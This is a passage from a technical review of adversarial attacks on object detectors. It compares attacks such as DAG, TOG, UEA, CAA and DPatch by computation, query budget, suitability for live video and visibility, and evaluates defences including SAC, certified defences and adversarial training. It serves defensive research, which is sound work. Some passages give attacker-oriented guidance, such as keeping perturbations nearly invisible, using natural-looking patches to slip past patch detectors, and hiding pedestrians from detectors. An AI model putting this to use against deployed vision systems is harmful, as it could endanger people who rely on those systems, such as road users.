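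Faster R-CNN scores 18.07 under UEA, far more than the 5% that Wei and colleagues reported. Chow and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, because their generator produces 300×300 images, which they had to enlarge to 600×600 for this detector. When they ran the detector at 300×300, its score under UEA was 3.86. An attacker who needs full strength at another resolution may therefore have to train another generator, which adds to F.

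The time each step takes also depends on the target. TOG's ten steps added 0.37 seconds per image on SSD300 and 0.66 on SSD512, less than half the time they added on Faster R-CNN. But SSD300 processes an image in only 0.02 seconds, so the attack takes as long as about 18 ordinary detections, compared with 11 on Faster R-CNN. A fast detector therefore takes less time to attack, but the attack takes longer relative to ordinary detection.

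### What extra time buys in transfer

In Chow and colleagues' test, attacks that spent more time on each image did not transfer better. DAG took five times as long as TOG, but neither lowered the accuracy of any of the four regression-based detectors by more than four points. UEA, by far the fastest per image, lowered the accuracy of all four by 29 to 40 points.

Both detectors in Wei and colleagues' experiments had a VGG16 backbone. The two YOLOv3 results show that UEA's perturbations, generated on a VGG16 detector, also worked on Darknet-53 and MobileNet backbones. Chow and colleagues attribute this transfer to UEA's high distortion, but their test doesn't separate the effect of distortion from that of the feature loss.

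Changing the source detector helped TOG more than extra steps probably would. Perturbations computed on SSD512 lowered YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 to 56.21, while those computed on Faster R-CNN left it at 79.47. The SSD512 perturbations also lowered Faster R-CNN to 35.98, and they took less than half as long to compute as the Faster R-CNN ones.

Newer attacks designed to transfer are much slower. Winter and colleagues report 84 seconds per image for CAA, 44 for OSFD and 17 for EBAD on one TITAN RTX graphics card. At those rates, the VOC test set would take nearly five days with CAA and about one day with EBAD. OSFD transfers to almost every detector in the 2026 benchmark, but CAA takes almost twice as long and does little damage to the newer detectors. How well an attack transfers seems to depend more on which features it disrupts and which model supplies the gradients than on how long it takes.

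Nguyen and colleagues also timed CAA, which they call CAT, and EBAD. With ten steps and two source detectors, CAA took 28.55 seconds per image, and EBAD took 27.27 or 32.32 seconds, depending on the target. The two attacks took about the same time in these tests, so the fivefold gap in Winter and colleagues' timings probably comes from different settings, such as the number of steps.

Part of EBAD's time goes to the additional source detectors. EBAD took 20.03 seconds with Faster R-CNN as its only source and 7.65 seconds with only YOLOv3. The sum, 27.68 seconds, is close to the time for the pair, so each new source seems to add roughly the time it takes alone. The extra time can be worthwhile. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on unseen detectors, four sources did more damage than two.

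Repeating the steps was a less effective use of computation. With two sources and Faster R-CNN as the target, EBAD removed 23.58% of the detector's mAP after one step and 22.55% after ten, although the ten steps took almost nine times as long. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the extra steps shrank the perturbation from the maximum of 10 per pixel value to an average of about 5.

### Queries to a detector the attacker doesn't have

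An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target can send it altered images and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. Each submission is a query. This may take little computation on the attacker's own computer, so the main limit may be the number of queries the target's owner tolerates.

Estimating gradients from queries takes much more computation than calculating them directly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value, but estimating it one value at a time would take about 270,000 queries for a single step on a 300×300 image. Practical attacks search more efficiently, but Nguyen and colleagues note that several works still allow 5,000 to 100,000 queries. They consider such numbers unrealistic because the target's defences may detect repeated queries, so they set their own limit at ten.

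Faster R-CNN needed 0.14 seconds per image in Chow and colleagues' test. At that speed, even without a limit on queries, 5,000 queries take about 12 minutes and 100,000 take almost four hours. On a live camera feed, the scene would change long before the search finished.

Published query counts can refer to steps that an attacker runs without contacting the target. Nguyen and colleagues use "queries" for the steps of a white-box attack, and list 50 to 100 for DAG and RAP and more than 600 for Daedalus. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can run all of these without the owner seeing them. Attacks that rely on transfer need no trial queries, but the attacker doesn't learn in advance whether the perturbation works. ZQA, a 2022 mislabelling attack, also needs no trial queries. It estimates beforehand which combinations of objects and wrong labels are most likely to succeed.

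EBAD took roughly three seconds per query in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Most of that time must go into running the attacker's own source detectors, because a single detection takes only a fraction of a second. Limiting the number of queries would stop the attacker from adjusting the perturbation to the target, however fast the attacker's hardware is.

### One photograph, live video and a camera out of reach

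For a single photograph, the computation needed for training beforehand matters most. An attacker who has the detector's gradients can run TOG or DAG in seconds, so training a generator or a patch would be wasteful. If the attacker is preparing the photograph to upload later, even CAA's 84 seconds are acceptable, and speed is a weak reason to prefer one per-image attack over another.

Live video limits c, regardless of F. Nguyen and colleagues cite a minimum of 10 frames per second for traffic and 2 to 3 for pedestrians, so the attack must finish each frame within 0.1 seconds for traffic or about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for pedestrians. UEA's generator takes 0.03 seconds, which meets both limits. TOG on SSD300 takes 0.37 seconds, which is fast enough only for slow scenes. DAG would need about 80 graphics cards in parallel to process 10 frames per second, and each frame would still arrive almost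 eight seconds late.

Taking fewer steps also saves time. Nguyen and colleagues found that on YOLOv3, one step of TOG's vanishing attack took 0.16 seconds and removed 24% of the detector's mAP, while ten steps of the untargeted attack took 0.85 seconds and removed 60%. On their graphics card, even one step is too slow for traffic, but a newer card might be fast enough.

A universal perturbation reduces the work per frame to a single addition. *TOG* (2020), an earlier paper by Chow and colleagues, describes the computation needed during the attack as almost zero, because the attacker computes the perturbation beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also start from a universal perturbation and refine it for each image. This raises c a little but makes the attack stronger, and may suit a video that leaves some time between frames.

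These whole-image attacks only work if the attacker can alter the camera's output before it reaches the detector. This applies to UEA, even though it can alter a frame in a hundredth of a second, and to universal perturbations, which must be added to every pixel the detector receives. An attacker without that access has to put something in the scene, such as a printed patch, and train it in advance.

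Nguyen and colleagues ran ten DPatch iterations in 4.51 seconds on Faster R-CNN and 1.04 seconds on YOLOv3, using a single GTX 1080. At that rate, the 200,000 iterations Liu and colleagues used would take only about 25 hours and 6 hours. The ten-iteration test lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.37%, but it doesn't show how strong a fully trained patch would be. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weak result to too few iterations and say DPatch needs 1,000 to 20,000, at most a tenth of what Liu and colleagues used. The figure of 20,000 may come from the graph in the DPatch paper whose axis ends there.

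Once printed, the patch needs no computation per frame. If the first print fails, the attacker may have to train the patch again with different colours, sizes or viewing angles. Each new attempt adds another F to the total computation, plus the time to print, place and test the patch.

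## How visible each kind of attack is, to people and to defences

Anyone looking at the scene can see a printed patch, but DAG and UEA are meant to go unnoticed. Whether they do depends partly on how one measures visibility, and software may still be able to remove a change that people overlook.

### How small DAG's changes are

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* measures the visibility of a perturbation r with the formula

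p = √( (1/K) Σₖ ‖rₖ‖₂² )

K is the number of pixels, and rₖ holds the changes to the red, green and blue values of pixel k on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing p by √3 and multiplying by 255 gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Detector | p, averaged over the test images | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| FR-ZF-07 | 0.0024 | 0.35 |
| FR-ZF-0712 | 0.0027 | 0.40 |
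| FR-VGG-07 | 0.0015 | 0.22 |
| FR-VGG-0712 | 0.0017 | 0.25 |

Even the sum of four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, has a p of only 0.0040, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

DAG's typical change to a pixel may also be too small to survive saving the image. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding erases any change below 0.5. Some of DAG's changes are much larger, up to nearly 10 in one of the paper's examples, and would survive. Xie and colleagues describe truncating pixel values to the valid range but don't mention rounding them, so it is unclear how much of the attack's effect would remain in a saved image.

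*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* disputes that DAG is always invisible. It shows four photographs that DAG altered in 1, 81, 133 and 41 iterations. The changes to the cat, after one iteration, are imperceptible, but those to the motorbike, after 81, are "very obvious". DAG's steps can add up to a change of 40 in 81 iterations, but a few images altered that much can have little effect on an average over thousands, so these examples don't contradict the averages above.

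Wei and colleagues call UEA's changes "always imperceptible", but support this only with pictures of the same four photographs. The measurements in their preprint are evidence against the claim. The full version of UEA made a typical change of 8.0 per colour value, which corresponds to a p of about 0.054, or 20 to 36 times DAG's values. The published version may differ because it uses other loss weights. On the available figures, DAG is less visible on average, even if it occasionally leaves obvious marks.

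### A patch and a whole-image change with the same score

A 40×40 patch on a 500×375 photograph covers 1,600 of 187,500 pixels, or 0.85%. Suppose it changes each colour value under it by 0.5, half the full range. Then ‖rₖ‖₂² is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 inside the patch and zero elsewhere, and

p = √(0.0085 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

The patch's p is 30 to 50 times DAG's, although the patch leaves more than 99% of the photograph unchanged. It is only about one and a half times the p for UEA's preprint version, whose perturbations Wei and colleagues consider invisible.

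A whole-image perturbation could have exactly the same p as the patch, if it changed every colour value by 11.8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual norms then disagree about which of the two is smaller:

| Measure | 40×40 patch | Whole-image change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed (L0) | 0.85% | 100% |
| Largest change (L∞) | 127.5 | 11.8 |
| L2 | 8,830 | 8,830 |

None of these norms depends on where the changed pixels are. If the attacker scattered the patch's 1,600 pixels across the photograph, all three values would stay the same, but a viewer would see specks instead of a square.

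Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, make a similar objection to L∞, which ignores how a change to one pixel affects its neighbours and the overall pattern. They use normalised cross-correlation (NCC) instead, which compares how the pixel values of the two images rise and fall around their means:

D = 1 − NCC(I, I′), where NCC(I, I′) = Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)(I′ᵢ − Ī′) / √( Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σᵢ (I′ᵢ − Ī′)² )

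I is the original image, I′ is the altered one, and the bars denote means. Their attack can stop as soon as D reaches a chosen limit, a control that DAG lacks. But halving the contrast of a whole photograph, which anyone would notice, leaves NCC at 1 and D at 0. D also sums over pixels regardless of position, so it doesn't distinguish the square from the specks either.

None of these formulas measures how suspicious an attack looks, which is different from how visible it is. A passer-by can see a sticker on a wall and assume it is decoration.

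### LPIPS in the 2026 benchmark

LPIPS passes both images through a trained classifier and measures the distance between the classifier's internal features for each. Winter and colleagues cite evidence that it matches people's judgements better than traditional measures. They calculated it for each attack in their benchmark, along with L∞, L2 and the structural similarity index (SSIM). The benchmark includes CAA and EBAD with different settings of their strength parameter ε.

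| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 7 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

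Winter and colleagues conclude that L∞ is misleading, and their main example is OSFD. It has the lowest L∞, 7, but its LPIPS is 0.19 (0.20 in their table), nearly double EBAD's 0.11 at a limit of 10.

The two numbers in this example come from different versions of the images, which weakens the example. OSFD resizes the photograph during the attack. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at OSFD's image size, but measured the other three values after resizing the result back. Changing every colour value by 7 in a 500×500 photograph, about the largest in VOC, gives an L2 of only 7 × √750,000 ≈ 6,060. OSFD's average L2 is 8,256, so the resized images must contain changes larger than 7. Some of the LPIPS score therefore probably comes from resizing rather than from the attack.

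Comparing CAA with EBAD supports the conclusion better. CAA at ε = 10 has a higher L∞ than EBAD at ε = 30 (43.5 compared with 30), but its LPIPS is a third as high.

L2 follows LPIPS much more closely. The two rank the eight rows in the same order, except that CAA at ε = 30 and Phantom Sponges swap places. Winter and colleagues suggest that attackers who want to stay unnoticed should limit L2 instead of L∞. That advice applies to whole-image perturbations. The 40×40 patch above has an L2 of about 8,830, close to OSFD's, but anyone would notice it. The benchmark leaves patches out because how visible they are depends on factors such as size, shape and how well they fit the scene.

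Winter and colleagues found attacks with an LPIPS score below 0.2 hardly perceptible and saw visible artefacts above 0.3. These thresholds are their own impression, and they acknowledge that a proper answer would take an in-depth study. A survey of viewers, like the one Ma and colleagues ran for their false traffic signs, would be more convincing. By the benchmark's thresholds, EBAD at ε = 10 and OSFD are both hardly perceptible, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.19 may not matter to a viewer.

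LPIPS also varies widely between photographs. CAA at ε = 30 has a mean LPIPS of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so some images are probably below 0.2 and others well above 0.4. An attacker who needs to alter only one photograph could check the LPIPS of that photograph instead of relying on the mean.

LPIPS may also overstate how visible OSFD and UEA are to people. Both attack the features inside a network, and LPIPS measures the distance between features, in this case those of AlexNet. This could inflate their LPIPS scores if different networks extract similar features, but the benchmark results don't show whether it did.

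### What a more visible perturbation gains

CAA has two settings, ε = 10 and ε = 30, and the higher one makes more visible changes. Against Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors that supply CAA's gradients, raising ε from 10 to 30 increases the share of mAP removed only from 89.0% to 95.7%. Against DETR, which CAA has no access to, the share rises from 23.9% to 54.7%, and against FCOS from 17.7% to 41.2%. An attacker with the target's gradients can therefore keep the changes nearly invisible and lose little effectiveness, while one who relies on transfer must make more visible changes or accept a much weaker attack.

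CAA does little damage to the newest detectors, YOLOX and DINO, even at ε = 30, where its LPIPS is in the range where Winter and colleagues saw artefacts.

### Finding a patch and painting over it

The visibility of a patch also gives software something to look for. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, developed a defence (SAC) that finds the patch, blacks it out and passes the rest of the image to an unchanged detector. (This Liu is not the author of DPatch.)

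SAC works in three steps:

1. A segmentation network, the patch segmenter, estimates for every pixel how likely it is to belong to a patch, and marks those above 0.5.
2. A shape-completion step fills in what the segmenter missed, on the assumption that the patch is a square.
3. SAC sets all marked pixels to zero and runs the detector.

The segmenter first trains on 55,000 images with patches made to fool a detector, then against patches made to fool the segmenter itself. The second stage doesn't involve the detector, so one segmenter can protect several detectors.

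Shape completion comes with a guarantee. Let M be the true mask of the patch and M̂ the segmenter's output. The Hamming distance d(M̂, M) counts the pixels on which they disagree. If

d(M̂, M) / (area of the patch) ≤ γ,

then the completed mask covers the whole patch. SAC achieves this by covering every square that is within that distance of M̂, since any one of them could be the real patch. Take a 100×100 patch and γ = 0.2. If the segmenter misses 1,500 pixels of the patch and wrongly marks 300 outside it, the two masks disagree on 1,800 pixels. That is below the limit of 2,000, and the entire patch disappears. If the segmenter misses 3,000, the guarantee no longer applies.

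The guarantee also requires a square patch of a size on SAC's list, which runs from 25 to 125 pixels on COCO. It covers only the removal of the patch, not whether the segmenter will be accurate enough under attack or whether the detector will recognise an object partly covered by a black square.

Liu, Levine and colleagues tested SAC on 1,000 COCO images with Faster R-CNN. They computed a new patch for each image and location, which is a stronger attack than a universal patch. The last column shows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the patch against the defence and the detector together.

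| Defence | Clean mAP | 100×100 patch | 100×100 patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression and the two smoothing methods look useful against attackers who ignore them, but add less than four points when the attacker takes them into account. SAC loses only one point to the adaptive attack and nothing on clean images. Most of its strength comes from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. Without that training or shape completion, mAP under the adaptive attack is 18.7. The training raises it to 40.5, and shape completion accounts for the rest of the gain.

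These results are impressive, but they don't prove robustness. Liu, Levine and colleagues used the strongest adaptive attack they could find, and someone else may find a stronger one.

They also report that SAC keeps Faster R-CNN above 40% mAP on COCO under DPatch. However, they ran DPatch for only 200 iterations, a thousandth of the number in the original experiments, so this is a weaker test than the full attack would be.

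An attacker could try to evade the segmenter by making the patch fainter. When Liu, Levine and colleagues lowered the limit on how far a patch could change each pixel in xView, a set of overhead images, SAC became less effective but still helped considerably. They suggest training the segmenter on fainter patches as well. Blacking out a faint patch also removes information about the scene that its pixels still hold.

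The evidence on printed patches is much thinner. APRICOT is a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make a detector report a particular object. SAC's test used 138 of these photographs, showing six of the patches. SAC lowered the attack's success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). Even without a defence, the patches failed in 127 of the photographs, probably in part because their makers had computed them on other detectors. The test also counts only false detections at the patch, so it doesn't measure whether SAC restores detections of objects that a patch has hidden.

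### What certified defences guarantee

A stronger attack could lower SAC's measured scores under attack. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a given image.

DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) addresses patches that hide objects. As Winter and colleagues describe it, a robustly trained image classifier scans every location in the image and estimates whether an object is there. If the classifier finds an object where the detector reports none, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Its guarantee covers only hiding attacks, not patches that add a false object, as a targeted DPatch does, or change a label. Liu, Levine and colleagues point out that DetectorGuard neither locates nor removes the patch, so a car that receives the alert still has no box for the hidden pedestrian.

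ObjectSeeker (Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tries to recover the object by masking out parts of the image, without knowing what the patch looks like or where it is. A separate procedure checks whether the result is provably robust. Any such guarantee requires a mask that covers the entire patch and still leaves enough of the object for the detector to recognise. This is easy when the patch is in a corner and the object is a bus in the middle of the picture, but much harder when the patch is on a person's chest, because the mask then removes part of the person. The patches that Thys and colleagues held in front of pedestrians are therefore a harder case for this kind of defence than DPatch.

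Chiang and colleagues (2020) used median smoothing to certify detectors against whole-image perturbations. The defence runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of the outputs, which a small change to the image can shift only by a limited amount. The guarantee holds only for perturbations within a set L2 norm. This limit suits attacks like DAG, whose changes are tiny, but not patches, which have a large L2 norm however small their area, so patch defences specify the patch's size or shape instead.

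### Patches that look natural

Attackers have responded to patch detection by making patches that look like ordinary pictures. The Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch (2021) uses a GAN to produce natural-looking images, and AdvART (2024) optimises a patch both to disrupt the detector and to resemble meaningful artwork. These patches are no harder to see than DPatch, but they look less suspicious to a viewer.

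A natural-looking patch also lacks some of the signs that defences look for. Winter and colleagues consider SAC less effective against such patches because its segmenter was trained on noisy ones. Jedi (2023) searches for regions of high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually unpredictable. A typical adversarial patch has high entropy, but a smooth, picture-like one could have lower entropy than the foliage behind it. PAD (2024), which needs no training, looks for regions that differ from their immediate surroundings and don't belong to the scene, so it may miss a patch that looks like a picture on a T-shirt or a poster on a wall.

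Winter and colleagues consider Jedi and PAD more promising than SAC against realistic patches, but they didn't test any of the three. Requiring a patch to look natural also limits the attacker, because it rules out many patterns, including some that might have worked better. A fair evaluation would measure both how much less effective the patch becomes and how often each defence misses it.

### Defences that check whether the scene makes sense

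A whole-image perturbation has no edges, so a defence can't cut it out, but it may still be able to detect it from the detector's output. SCEME (2020) learns which objects and surroundings normally go together and flags detections that don't fit. DAG seems particularly easy to catch this way, because its random labels can make the detector label every dog in a living room as a bus.

CAA relabels neighbouring objects to match the false one, which should make its output harder to flag. ADC, an attack from 2022, is designed both to deceive the detector and to pass the consistency check. An attack can therefore be invisible in the pixels but obvious in the list of detections, or the other way round.

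### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a detector's training data so that it learns to give the right answer on them. To compare the attacks in their benchmark as training material, Winter and colleagues took a YOLOv3 trained on COCO and trained it further on the VOC 2007 training photographs, altered by one attack or a mixture of two. The table gives the resulting mAP on clean test photographs and under four attacks. OSFD here uses YOLOv3's gradients.

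| Further training on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean photographs | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
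| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD gives the best protection overall, although a detector trained only on OSFD does slightly better against OSFD, and the same holds for EBAD and Phantom Sponges. An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest score in each row matters most. For the mixture it is 64.8, compared with 53.5 for OSFD alone, 53.0 for CAA and 49.4 for EBAD. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the different aims of the two attacks, because EBAD mainly changes labels while OSFD also disrupts the boxes. Mixing OSFD with CAA, another mislabelling attack, in the same proportions helped less, with an mAP of 58.4 under EBAD.

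Training on the mixture lowers mAP on clean photographs by 2.8 points. Training on EBAD alone lowers it by 7.1 points and protects less well. Including clean photographs in the training set is a poor way to reduce this loss. When only a quarter of the images came from CAA and the rest were clean, the detector regained 2 points on clean photographs, but its score under OSFD dropped from 53.0 to 23.0.

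The same mixture had a similar effect on Faster R-CNN but lowered its clean score more, from 79.3 to 74.3. It raised the detector's mAP from 3.4 to 65.8 under OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN, and from 24.9 to 62.1 under EBAD at ε = 50.

These gains probably overstate the protection against an attacker who has the defended detector. The scores suggest that Winter and colleagues reused attack images computed on the original network instead of computing new ones for each retrained detector. After training on OSFD, YOLOv3 scores 73.9 under CAA at ε = 10, slightly more than its 73.5 on clean photographs. Even further training on clean photographs alone raises the score under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a closer match between the training and test photographs. The attack may also be weaker because its perturbations were fitted to the old weights.

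The result was different in the patch experiments by Liu, Levine and colleagues, where the attacker targeted the retrained detector. Adversarial training raised mAP under attack by only 4.2 points and lowered it by 8.8 points on clean images. Training took ten passes through COCO, each about 32 hours on ten graphics cards. The two experiments also differ in the kind of attack and the training procedure, so recomputing the attack doesn't explain the whole difference in results. Running OSFD and EBAD on the gradients of the retrained YOLOv3 would show how much of its robustness remains when the attacks target it directly.

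Starting with a backbone that already resists attacks may be a better first step than retraining the whole detector on attacked images. Winter and colleagues cite Li, Chen and Hu (2025), who built an ordinary detector on a backbone trained as a classifier to resist attacks. This made the detector considerably more robust without changing its design.
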